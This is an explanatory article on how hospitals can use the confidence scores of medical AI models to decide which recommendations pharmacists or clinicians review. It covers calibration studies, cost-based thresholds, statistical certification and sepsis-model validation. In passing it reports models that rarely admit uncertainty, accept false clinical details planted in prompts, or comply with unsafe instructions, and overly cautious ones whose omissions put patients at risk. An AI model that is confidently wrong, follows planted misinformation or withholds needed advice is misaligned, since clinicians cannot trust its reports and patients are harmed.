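Models may contain information about their errors even when their stated confidence is a poor guide to them. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues describe a comparison on medical image questions in which probes and scores based on token probabilities often supported safer automation than stated confidence did, although results varied by model and type of question. In Kumaran's research, token probabilities also tracked correctness more closely than stated confidence did.

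*TCMQA* (2026), a benchmark of about 38,000 questions on traditional Chinese medicine, measured the margin by which each model favored its chosen answer. Accuracy rose with this margin in every family of models tested. But the scale differed so much between models that a margin of 3 indicated different levels of confidence in each, so a hospital would need a new threshold if it switched models.

The benchmark also compares the average margin on right and wrong answers. The difference was 9.5 for Qwen2.5-14B and 3.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, though the two were about equally accurate. This doesn't show that Qwen2.5-14B separates right from wrong answers three times as well, because doubling all of a model's margins would double the difference without changing how the answers rank. AUROC depends only on that ranking, so it would be a fairer comparison.

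### Models rarely say that they can't tell

A model can decline to answer instead of giving a score. Machcha and colleagues tested this in January 2026 with about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from a US medical licensing exam dataset and AMBOSS, a commercial question bank. They used GPT-4.1-mini to remove the most important fact from each question and added an option to abstain in some versions.

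Clinical questions often lack a key fact in the same way, for example when a chart has no recent creatinine. Human reviewers checked whether abstaining was appropriate in a sample of 50 questions answered by Qwen models. They judged that a clinician would hold back or ask for more information in 38 of the 49 altered questions they labeled. The models abstained in only five of these 38 cases (13%) and answered the other 33. They also abstained unnecessarily in two other cases, so five of their seven abstentions were appropriate.

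The prompt may explain part of this, because it did not encourage abstaining. It told models that one of the options was correct and asked them to make their "best effort" to select it. Turning on the Qwen models' "thinking" mode, which makes them reason more before answering, made them slightly less likely to abstain.

The study also reports an abstention rate of zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but this is weak evidence about whether they abstain, because the zeros may be missing data. It lists zero for both models even on questions with no option to abstain, where the entries for other models are blank.

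Philipp and colleagues compared models with physicians in July 2026. Five models answered 3,800 German medical questions. Ten physicians and nine models then graded the answers as correct or incorrect, or chose a third label if they lacked the expertise to judge. The typical physician used this third label for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models used it for at most 0.51% of answers overall.

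Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate grader, never used the label. Its grades matched the physicians' consensus 87.8% of the time on a core set of 200 questions, and it gave a definite verdict in the other 12% of cases too. The two smallest models used the label most often, but not in a helpful pattern. Qwen3-4B used it for 4.9% of answers to the easiest questions and 3.6% of answers to the hardest.

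This comparison has limits too. The physicians varied widely in how often they used the label, and Philipp and colleagues ran the models at their lowest available reasoning settings. The models also graded other models' answers while able to see a reference answer, which is easier than advising on a patient. They did not test whether the answers that graders declined to judge were more likely to be wrong, so a higher rate of declining would not necessarily be better. A model that declined 14% of hard questions at random would catch only about 14% of its errors on those questions, while creating extra work for doctors.

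### Training a model to state its confidence

Senoglu and colleagues trained two small models, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, to give better confidence scores for questions about medical images. They created four versions of each training question by combining the original image or a black one with the original answer options or altered ones. Each model answered each version ten times. If six answers were right, training pushed the model's stated confidence toward 0.6.

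The black images teach the model to base its confidence on the image. If accuracy falls from 80% to 30% without the image, confidence should also fall by about 50 percentage points. A model whose confidence stays at 0.90 is probably relying on clues in the wording. Without this part of the training, MedGemma's AUROC fell by about a fifth on the dataset it had trained on.

The table shows results for new questions from the training dataset (OmniMedVQA) and for two datasets the models had not trained on. A lower ECE is better, and an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

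| Model and test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, training dataset | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.628 | 0.926 |
| MedGemma-4B, PMC-VQA (new) | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.533 | 0.640 |
| MedGemma-4B, MedXpertQA (new, hardest) | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.486 | 0.514 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, training dataset | 0.381 | 0.136 | 0.567 | 0.884 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, PMC-VQA (new) | 0.504 | 0.058 | 0.517 | 0.703 |
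| Qwen2-VL-7B, MedXpertQA (new, hardest) | 0.790 | 0.314 | 0.501 | 0.487 |

On average, both calibration and discrimination improved. Calibration improved most on the new datasets and became slightly worse for MedGemma on the dataset it had trained on. Discrimination improved most on the training dataset, less on PMC-VQA, and not meaningfully on MedXpertQA, where the models answered only about one question in five correctly. On MedXpertQA, the main effect of training was to lower the models' confidence scores. A threshold could then block most of their answers, which is safer than showing them, but it could not separate the few correct answers from the incorrect ones.

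A competing method, SteerConf, did better on calibration but worse on discrimination. It queries the model several times with prompts that encourage more or less caution, and combines the results. On the training dataset, it gave MedGemma an ECE of 0.050 and an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.184 and 0.926 after training. SteerConf gave most answers a score close to the model's average accuracy, so a threshold could not reliably separate correct answers from wrong ones.

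The training itself takes fairly little computation. It changes less than 0.1% of each model's parameters, and one pass through the 4,000 training questions takes about an hour on one processor. Preparing the data takes more work, because it means generating ten answers to each of four versions of every question, or 160,000 in total. The training also requires access to the model's parameters, so a hospital could not do this with most commercial models.

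### Better uncertainty for risk predictions

*CURA* (2026), from researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, describes a way to train the uncertainty of language models that predict a patient's risk from clinical notes. The researchers first adapt a model to the prediction task. They then train it to give higher uncertainty to predictions that are likely to be wrong and to move each patient's estimated risk toward the rate of events among patients with similar notes. This second adjustment gives extra weight to groups near the line between high and low risk.

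The second part addresses the overconfidence that can come from training on individual outcomes. If 40 of 100 similar patients become seriously ill, a risk of 40% is reasonable for each of them. But each patient either becomes ill or doesn't, so a model that learns only from those outcomes may become too certain that a patient will or won't become ill. Miller's *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn’t know* reports that the original models often showed almost no uncertainty. CURA assigned higher uncertainty to difficult high-risk cases, which could help clinicians decide which patients to review first.

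CURA improved calibration on all five prediction tasks with all three language models tested, while discrimination stayed about the same. Sizhe Wang, who developed the method, describes this as "no loss" in the ability to tell high-risk from low-risk cases. The more cautious wording in the paper's abstract is that CURA doesn't substantially compromise discrimination. Discrimination here measures how well patients are ranked by risk. To use CURA's uncertainty for a threshold, a hospital would also need to see how well it ranks predictions by how likely they are to be wrong.

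All five tasks used one critical care dataset, MIMIC-IV, and the team still plans to extend the method to broader groups of patients. CURA estimates risk and does not write advice, so it could help identify a patient who is likely to deteriorate but would not provide a confidence score for a recommended dose of apixaban.

### What is known about newer models

Most of these medical results come from small or older models. The brain scan study used open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, some from 2026, and the training methods used even smaller ones. Machcha and colleagues tested commercial models from 2024 and 2025. The newest commercial models in the grading study, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, are smaller, faster versions of their makers' products. No calibration results on medical tasks turned up for the frontier models of late 2026, though unpublished ones may exist.

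General tests of large models are more encouraging. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports accuracy and Brier scores for models released up to early 2026. A useful baseline for the Brier score is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which software would get by giving every answer the same confidence score, equal to its overall accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with one constant score |
|---|---|---|---|
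| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 (standard setting) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The three large models scored better than a constant confidence would, so their stated confidence must contain some information about which answers are right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worse than the constant. So did MedGemma-4B before its training, even on the easiest of the three image datasets, with a Brier score of 0.219 compared with 0.208 for the constant (lower is better). Results from small medical models may therefore understate how useful stated confidence would be with a large model.

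However, a large model can still be badly overconfident on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on 87 open problems from a branch of mathematics. On average, it estimated its chance of resolving a problem at 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3% of them. Prescribing is very different from unsolved mathematics, and a doctor's everyday questions are much easier for these models. But a confidence threshold is most useful for cases that are hard for the model, such as a rare disease or a patient with several interacting conditions, and good average results on easier questions are weak evidence of how it will perform on those cases.

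## Choosing the threshold: costs, coverage and guarantees

Even if the software's confidence scores are reliable, a hospital has to decide how low a score can be before the software flags a recommendation. If the threshold is too high, pharmacists check many recommendations that are fine, and if it is too low, avoidable errors get through. A round number such as 0.90 is easy to choose, but it suits only one balance between the work of checking and the harm from mistakes.

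### Weighing a review against an error

C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for setting a threshold in papers from 1957 and 1970 about machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could use a "reject option" and pass a doubtful character to a person instead of guessing. A hospital faces much the same choice when it decides whether someone should check a dose.

Let p be the probability that a recommendation is right, R the cost of an extra review, and E the cost of an error that reaches the patient. Without a flag, the average cost is (1 − p) × E. With a flag it is R, provided the review always catches the error. Skipping the review is cheaper when (1 − p) × E is less than R, so the rule is:

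leave unflagged if p > 1 − R/E

If an error costs 10 times as much as a review, the threshold is 1 − 1/10, or 0.90. If it costs 50 times as much, the threshold is 0.98.

The ratio is hard to estimate. Suppose a pharmacist's review costs $10 and a serious bleed costs $50,000. If one wrong apixaban dose in 100 leads to such a bleed, the average error costs $500 and the ratio is 1 to 50. If only one in 500 does, the average error costs $100 and the ratio is 1 to 10. A hospital may not know which rate is closer to the truth, and dollars are a poor measure of the harm a bleed does to a patient. But the formula still shows what a given threshold implies. A threshold of 0.80, for example, is high enough only if an error is no worse than five reviews.

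Real reviews miss some errors. If c is the share that the extra review catches, the rule becomes:

leave unflagged if p > 1 − R/(c × E)

At a ratio of 1 to 50, the threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.96 if review catches only half of the errors. The lower threshold produces fewer flags, which makes sense because each flag now prevents less harm for the same money. Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors as flags become more common, since clinicians already override most drug alerts.

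Reviewers can also change a correct recommendation to a wrong one. If they did this to 1% of the correct recommendations they reviewed and still caught half of the errors, the threshold would drop further, to about 0.94.

A single threshold won't suit every drug because E varies: a wrong dose of a blood thinner is more likely to kill than a wrong dose of a skin cream. *CURE-AI*, a proposed framework for handling uncertainty in clinical software, scales the threshold to the clinical risk of the decision. It also lets the threshold vary with the user's role, so a senior specialist could have a looser one than other staff. This looser threshold is consistent with the formula if specialists catch more errors without a flag, because flags then add less benefit.

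The hospital should apply these costs in the software around the model, because telling the model about them may not work. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer and checked whether several frontier models abstained more often when the penalty was higher. The models adjusted neither their stated confidence nor their decisions about whether to answer.

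In the radiology benchmark RadLE 2.0, a correct diagnosis given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. With this one-to-one ratio, a confident answer raises the expected score whenever its probability of being right is above 0.50, a much lower threshold than 0.90. Even so, the benchmark's developers concluded that several of the 16 models would have scored much better if they had answered less often.

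Claude Fable 5 scored highest among the models, with 758 out of a possible 2,000 points, compared with 988.7 for a panel of radiologists. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, and Muse Spark 1.1 did best on a separate measure of when to hand a case to a person. A hospital that chose its model by accuracy alone would therefore not have picked the one that best judged when to hand over a case.

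### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe what a threshold does in practice. Coverage is the share of recommendations that clear it, and selective risk is the error rate among those recommendations:

coverage = unflagged recommendations / all recommendations

selective risk = wrong unflagged recommendations / unflagged recommendations

The table compares several thresholds on the 1,000 invented recommendations from the discussion of calibration. It gives total cost in units of one review and assumes that every review catches any error.

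| Threshold | Coverage | Unflagged errors | Selective risk | Total cost if an error costs 10 reviews | Total cost if an error costs 50 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0% | 0 | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.90 | 60% | 60 | 10% | 1,000 | 3,400 |
| 0.70 | 90% | 150 | 16.7% | 1,600 | 7,600 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 200 | 20% | 2,000 | 10,000 |

At a ratio of 1 to 50, the formula gives a threshold of 0.98. No recommendation scores that high, so the software flags all 1,000 and the threshold saves no work.

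If an error costs as much as 10 reviews, the threshold is 0.90 and the 600 recommendations scored 0.95 go unflagged. Of these, 60 are wrong, and those errors cost as much as the 600 skipped reviews, so the hospital only breaks even. Had the scores been accurate, there would have been 30 errors, and the hospital would have saved the cost of 300 reviews. The formula requires the true probability of being right, which here is 0.90 rather than 0.95.

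A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. For these recommendations, the risk is 10% at 60% coverage, 16.7% at 90% and 20% at 100%. If the scores ranked recommendations at random, the curve would be flat at 20%. With a perfect ranking, it would stay at zero up to 80% coverage, because 80% of the recommendations are correct.

The curve can mislead a hospital that uses it only to find an acceptable selective risk, because selective risk is an average. Suppose one error is as bad as five reviews, so the software should flag any recommendation less than 80% likely to be right. If the hospital required only a selective risk of at most 20%, it could turn off the flags, since 20% of all the recommendations are wrong. The errors would then be as bad as 1,000 reviews. With a threshold of 0.90, the errors and reviews together would be as bad as 700 reviews.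 The average looks acceptable because the safest recommendations offset a group that is wrong 30% of the time.

*R-GCRED*, a system for depression screening, weights a missed case twice as heavily as a false alarm, but sets its rule for withholding recommendations separately. If the only choice were whether to recommend follow-up, this weighting would mean recommending it once the probability of depression exceeded one third. But the weighting applies only to patients for whom the system gives a recommendation. It withheld one in 8.7% of cases, either because its predictions varied too much across 30 runs or because it had too little supporting evidence. A clinic with very few staff to assess the withheld cases would have to adjust the limits on variation and evidence directly.

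### What the software can do with a low score

When the score is low, the software can raise a flag, withhold the recommendation, ask for missing data, or refer the case to a specialist.

*When silence is safer*, a review of research on language models that decline to answer in healthcare, distinguishes two reasons for a model not to answer. The model may be uncertain, or the answer could cause harm, for example if someone asks how to get around a pharmacy's limits on opioids. A confidence threshold deals only with uncertainty, because a model can be very confident in a harmful answer. The review also found that most systems rely on auxiliary tools to decide when to abstain.

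Models need such tools because they rarely abstain on their own. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (2026) removed the correct answer from medical multiple-choice questions and added the option "I abstain". The models seldom chose it, even when the researchers hid the question.

Whether to flag or withhold depends on how useful the low-scoring recommendations are. In the table, 400 recommendations fall below the 0.90 threshold, and 260 of them are correct. Doctors can still use those 260 if they are flagged, but withholding removes them along with the 140 errors.

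Withholding also assumes that the doctor will do better alone. Let q be the probability that the doctor would be wrong without advice, and R the cost of the extra time to decide. If the doctor would follow any recommendation on the screen, the rule is:

show the recommendation if p > 1 − q − R/E

For a doctor who is wrong 10% of the time on such cases and a ratio of 1 to 50, the software should show any recommendation that is more than 88% likely to be right. For a doctor who is wrong 30% of the time, the threshold falls to 68%. It could therefore make sense to withhold a recommendation from a cardiologist but show the same one to a doctor who seldom prescribes the drug.

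In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere built this comparison into a system called CoDoC, which decides whether to use the AI's result or defer to the clinician. It learned to do this from past cases that each included an AI score, a clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. The approach needs records of what clinicians decided without the AI, which a hospital may be unable to collect once everyone uses the software.

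Too much caution can also be dangerous. ZDNet Korea's *AI 의사 못 믿겠네…심각한 오류 4건 중 3건이 '진단 누락'* reports that Stanford and Harvard researchers tested 31 AI models on 100 real consultations, using 4,249 possible actions that specialists had rated as helpful or harmful. More than three quarters of the severe errors were omissions, such as not ordering a necessary test. A dummy system that always advised doing nothing put patients at risk of severe harm in one of every 3.5 cases, which was worse than any model tested.

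Safety was highest for moderately cautious models. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to be more cautious made it less safe, while telling GPT-5, which had been very cautious, to be less so made it safer. Withholding advice is much less risky than advising a doctor to do nothing, because the doctor can still act. But if the doctor takes a blank screen to mean that nothing needs to be done, the effect could be the same.

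### Asking for what is missing

If the software can identify a gap in the data, a question about that gap is more useful to the doctor than a warning, which does not specify what to check. In *How to create "humble" AI* (MIT News), an international team led by MIT describes a system that compares its confidence with the available evidence. If its confidence is too high for that evidence, the system can flag the mismatch and request specific tests or history, or recommend a specialist.

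According to the project's page, *BODHI Framework*, the team's BODHI framework sorts cases by clinical complexity and the model's confidence. If confidence is high, the software proceeds with a routine case but offers alternatives in a complex one. If confidence is low, it asks clarifying questions, and if the stakes are also high, it refers the case to a human expert. An earlier version, described in *Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026), sorted cases by complexity and stakes instead, and high stakes alone were enough to bring in a person. The cost formula supports this rule, because the threshold approaches 1 as an error becomes more harmful.

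*An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Arslan et al., 2026, BMJ Health & Care Informatics) reports a test of the BODHI framework on 200 difficult cases. With BODHI, the share of responses that included appropriate clarifying questions rose from 7.8% to 97.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from zero to 73.5% for GPT-4o-mini. More questions did not always mean much better answers, since overall response quality improved by 16.6 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini but only 2.2 for GPT-4o-mini.

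A model that asks a question 97% of the time is hardly using a threshold. That rate may be appropriate when important information is missing, but doctors would tire of it if it were the same for complete charts. A better test would mix complete and incomplete charts and also count unnecessary questions. Both models are also small and fairly old. The MIT team is now introducing the framework to clinicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health, which should give a better idea of how many questions they will tolerate.

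*CURE-AI* gives a rule for when the software should request more data. It separates epistemic uncertainty, which more information could reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and would remain even with complete data. When epistemic uncertainty is high and an input is missing, the software requests that input. When aleatoric uncertainty is high, with complete data and stable factors behind the prediction, it tells the clinician that further tests will not help, which can spare the patient pointless blood tests.

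A missing value may not be worth asking for if it can't change the recommendation. Apixaban is given at a lower dose when a patient meets two of three criteria, which are based on age, weight and creatinine. A 70-year-old who weighs 80 kg meets neither the age nor the weight criterion, so the dose is 5 mg whatever the creatinine result. An 82-year-old of the same weight already meets the age criterion, so a high creatinine result would halve the dose.

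For the 82-year-old with an outdated weight, the CURE-AI rule would not trigger a request, because her record already contains a weight. Developers could treat any weight older than, say, three months as missing. The software would then ask someone to weigh her whenever a different weight could change the dose. This would catch the error even if the recommendation scored 0.99, and weighing her takes about a minute.

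A model might also learn to recognize when a case has too little information for a definite diagnosis. *The value of doubt* (Sui, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) discusses ConfiDx, a language model that Zhou and colleagues trained to do this. Such a model would help most with open diagnostic questions, where nobody can list all the necessary inputs in advance.

If no further data would settle the question, the software can refer the case to a specialist. Specialists cost more than ordinary reviewers but catch more errors, so a hospital may want two thresholds. Suppose an ordinary review costs one unit and catches half of the errors, a specialist's review costs five units and catches 95%, and a missed error costs 50 units. The cheapest policy is then to leave recommendations with confidence above 0.96 unflagged, flag those between about 0.82 and 0.96 for ordinary review, and refer those below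 about 0.82 to a specialist.

### How many local cases a hospital needs

A formula can give a target, but the hospital still has to find out whether its software meets it. Suppose it fixes a threshold in advance and wants at most 5% of unflagged recommendations to be wrong. Pharmacists review some unflagged recommendations and find no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases would be:

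0.95ⁿ

If the error rate were 5%, the chance of finding no errors in 59 cases would be 4.8%. If the hospital finds none in 59 cases, it can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most 5%. For a limit of 1%, it needs 299 cases without an error, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

These numbers count only recommendations that clear the threshold. At 60% coverage, the software would have to produce about 100 recommendations to yield 59 that clear it, and about 500 to yield 299. The hospital would also need more cases to support the 5% limit if any were wrong, 93 with one error and 124 with two.

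Good software can easily fail this test. If only 2% of its unflagged recommendations were wrong, it would still make at least one error in 59 cases about 70% of the time. A hospital that expects a few errors should therefore plan a larger sample from the start. It can't keep adding cases until the result looks good, because each extra look raises the chance that unsafe software passes by luck.

The cases must also be independent. One misleading chart can cause several errors, so 59 recommendations for 10 patients provide less evidence than one recommendation for each of 59 patients.

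### Choosing among many thresholds

Most hospitals won't know the best threshold in advance. They could try 100 of them on the same cases and keep the lowest one that passes, but the more thresholds they try, the more likely it is that an unsafe one passes by chance. Learn-then-Test, a method developed by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, corrects for this. In its simplest form it works as follows:

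1. The hospital collects local cases and has reviewers mark each recommendation as right or wrong.
2. It lists the candidate thresholds and chooses a tolerance, the highest selective risk it will accept.
3. For each threshold, it calculates an upper limit on the selective risk, with a margin for chance.
4. It makes that margin wider to allow for the number of thresholds it tries.
5. It keeps the lowest threshold whose upper limit is within the tolerance.

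If a hospital tests 100 candidate thresholds and accepts a 5% overall chance of passing any of them wrongly, it can allow each one only a 0.05% chance. To show an error rate of at most 5%, a threshold would then need 149 cases without an error, instead of the 59 needed when testing a single threshold. If no threshold passes, the hospital has no certificate and should keep reviewing everything.

The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the ones used for the test. Statisticians call this exchangeability, which means roughly that the old and new cases could be shuffled together and no one could tell them apart. A new scanner, a different mix of patients or an update to the model can break this assumption, and the hospital then has to collect and label new cases. The guarantee also depends on the reviewers' labels, so it does not cover errors in the record that the reviewers miss.

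### What local labels can buy

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, measured how much work a certified threshold could save. They tested nine ways to estimate confidence on five open models that answer questions about medical images. The questions came from three benchmarks: SLAKE (X-rays, CT and MRI scans), GMAI-MMBench (many specialties) and PATH-VQA (pathology slides).

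A hospital without labelled local cases has to choose a threshold without testing it on its own cases. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried a fixed threshold of 0.8 with two of the methods. In 12 of the 28 settings where any answers cleared it, more than 20% of those answers were wrong. They also tested choosing a threshold from local cases with no margin for chance, taking the lowest one that kept the error rate within 20% on half of the data. On the other half, the error rate exceeded 20% in 14 of 36 settings, compared with only one of 20 for thresholds certified with Learn-then-Test.

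That reliability came with low coverage. For BICR, a probe trained on ordinary photographs, 1,000 labeled SLAKE questions were enough to certify a threshold at a tolerance of 20%, and 6.8% of answers pooled over the five models cleared it. When the researchers used half of those questions to retrain the probe and the other half to certify the threshold, coverage rose to 37.6%. Both approaches used the same number of labels, so the improvement came from using them differently.

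Pooling hides large differences between models. The table gives results for BICR on SLAKE, with 1,000 labels and a tolerance of 20%.

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage, all labels used for the threshold | Coverage, half used to retrain the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 30.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 54.1% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 38.2% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
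| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 0% | 0% |

The least accurate model got no certificate with either approach, so its hospital would have to review every answer. Retraining can also lower certified coverage when labels are scarce. With 500 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B had a certified coverage of 48.7% when all of them were used to set the threshold, but only 5.1% when half were used for retraining. The retrained probe may have ranked answers better, but the remaining 250 questions were too few to prove it.

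A tolerance of 20% is far too loose for most prescribing. At 10%, no threshold could be certified for the five models together, though a few could be for single models, with coverage of up to 26.9%. At 5%, no threshold could be certified with any method or number of labels tried. Even 5% is too high if one error is as bad as 50 reviews.

The usual measures of a confidence score, AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE), did not predict which methods would have the most certified coverage. On GMAI-MMBench, BICR and a simple score based on token entropy had almost the same AUROC (0.627 and 0.625), but certified coverage was 2.1% for BICR and 7.1% for token entropy. On SLAKE, the method with the lowest ECE, 3.1%, had less certified coverage than token entropy, whose scores aren't probabilities. AUROC and ECE are averages over all answers, whereas coverage at a strict threshold depends on how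 few errors there are among the highest-scoring answers. A hospital that compares products should therefore ask for the coverage at its own error tolerance.

The study also shows how much independence between answers matters. All five models answered each question, and several could get the same difficult question wrong. When the researchers wrongly treated the five answers as independent, BICR's certified coverage on SLAKE rose from 6.0% to 26.9%, but its threshold failed to keep errors within 20% on new questions. SLAKE also has several questions about each image, so the same images appeared in both halves of the data. After the researchers corrected for this, the 37.6% fell to 30.6% and the 6.8% fell to zero.

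Some of what the retrained probe learned had little to do with the images. A simple classifier that saw only the text of the question ranked answers better than the original BICR on all three benchmarks, presumably because some kinds of question are easier for these models. The retrained probe had learned more than this classifier, since its certified coverage on SLAKE was 37.6%, compared with the classifier's 13.3%. But when the researchers replaced medical images with unrelated photographs and a model's answer stayed the same, none of the trained probes gave that answer a lower score. A doctor might take a high score to mean that the model has found clear evidence in the scan, when it may only mean that the question is an easy type.

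These results come from small general-purpose models answering benchmark questions, with a language model grading the answers for correctness. A better model could meet a stricter tolerance, but it would still need its own certificate, based on the hospital's cases.

### Listing several answers

Software can list every answer that remains plausible instead of deciding whether to flag one answer. Conformal prediction is a way to do this with a guarantee about how often the list includes the right answer. Suppose a hospital wants the list to include the right dose for at least 90% of patients and has 99 reviewed cases. For each case, it subtracts the model's probability for the right dose from 1. It sorts the results from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. If this value is 0.93, then for each new patient the software lists every dose with a probability of at least 0.07.

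If the model assigned probabilities of 0.88 to 5 mg of apixaban and 0.12 to 2.5 mg, the list would contain both doses. If the 90th value had been 0.80, the cutoff would be 0.20 and the doctor would see only 5 mg. The 90% is an average over patients and depends on the same exchangeability assumption as Learn-then-Test. Researchers also call it coverage, although here the word means how often the list contains the right answer.

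The guarantee doesn't limit the length of the list, so a weak model can meet it with a list of nearly every option, which is of little use to a doctor. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested the method with two open models on medical exam questions. The lists met the guarantee in every setting but were informative only when the model was accurate. Withholding low-confidence answers made a substantial difference only for the most accurate model, even though temperature scaling had removed most of the calibration error.

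## Confident errors that a threshold does not catch

A confident error is a wrong recommendation whose confidence score is above the threshold. It appears on the doctor's screen without a warning, just as a correct one would. Tang and Chen describe two models that are wrong equally often. Only one of them reports lower confidence when it is wrong, so a threshold is useful only with that model.

Even well-calibrated scores allow some confident errors. These errors may be scattered among all kinds of patients, or they may mostly affect patients whose recorded weight is out of date. The scores look equally well calibrated in both cases, but clustered errors have a common cause, which the hospital can look for with checks that don't depend on the score.

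| Cause | Why the score can stay high | A check that doesn't use the score |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong or outdated input | The advice fits the record | Test the age and plausibility of the inputs |
| A new hospital or group of patients | The scores reflect other patients | Validate and monitor the software locally |
| A rare condition | "No" is nearly always the right answer | Count missed patients separately for each condition |
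| A mistake shared by every sample | The repeated answers agree | Search for evidence against the answer |
| An unsafe instruction | The model complies consistently | Apply fixed rules outside the model |

### The right calculation from the wrong weight

In the apixaban case, the chart overstates the patient's weight, so the model recommends 5 mg instead of 2.5 mg. Every kind of confidence score depends on that same chart. A better model would apply the label's dosing rule more reliably and might give the wrong dose an even higher score.

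Models often accept false information in a prompt. Medical Economics (2025) reports that six language models, tested on 300 cases from physicians, repeated or elaborated on made-up diseases, laboratory values or clinical signs in up to 83% of cases. Cautionary prompts lowered the rate but did not eliminate the errors. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the health system's chief AI officer warns that one misleading phrase can lead to "a confident yet entirely wrong answer". A patient's outdated weight is probably harder to spot than an invented disease, because it was once correct.

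The software may also have the wrong patient's data. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites work by Klang and colleagues in which six models made 1.2 million tool calls to health records and frequently failed to detect mismatched patient identities. If the software opens the chart of another patient with the same name, every value in it may be recent and consistent. An ordinary program can compare the patient identifiers before the language model receives any data.

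Besides setting a date limit for weights, a hospital could have the software recalculate the dose for a range of plausible weights. With a margin of ±10%, a recorded weight of 64 kg becomes a range of 57.6 to 70.4 kg. The dose for this patient changes at 60 kg, so the software would prompt someone to weigh her. For an 82-year-old with the same creatinine and a recorded weight of 80 kg, the dose is the same across the whole range of 72 to 88 kg, so no prompt would appear.

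This check would miss larger errors. If the recorded weight were 74 kg, the range would start at 66.6 kg and the software would still recommend 5 mg, so a hospital would need the date limit too. The case for using both checks is based on arithmetic, not on a trial. A hospital could estimate the extra work by running both checks on last year's apixaban prescriptions and counting how many patients staff would have had to weigh.

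### A sepsis model in new hospitals

A model can also be wrong because its new patients differ from those it was trained on. The best-known example is Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and alerts clinicians when the score is above the hospital's threshold. The score estimates risk, not confidence in a recommendation, but a low score works much like a confident "no" because it triggers no alert.

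*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* summarizes an independent 2021 validation in which the model performed poorly in hospitalized patients. At standard alert thresholds, it identified only 33% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. At those rates, in a hospital where 60 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the model would flag about 165 patients, about 145 of whom don't have sepsis, and miss 40 of the 60 who do.

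*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible reasons for these results. One is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the score may rise only after someone has noticed the problem.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. To compare the systems, they found the threshold in each at which the model identified 60% of sepsis cases.

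| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | AUROC | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the original at all four, where 7% to 14% of the original's alerts were correct. But a threshold that works in one health system may not work in another, even after local tuning. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, its model would have found fewer than 60% of the cases. If Emory had used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would have found more cases but produced more false alarms.

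The 60% figure also leaves out some of the earliest cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and they excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of sepsis cases, so finding 60% of the rest means finding only about 42% of all cases.

The results also depend on whether researchers count hospital stays or individual scores. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published in June 2026, reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when every score counts. At a threshold of 25, 14.5% of alerts were correct by the first method. By the second, about 4% were correct,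 or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Nurses and doctors receive individual alerts, so the lower figure better describes their work.

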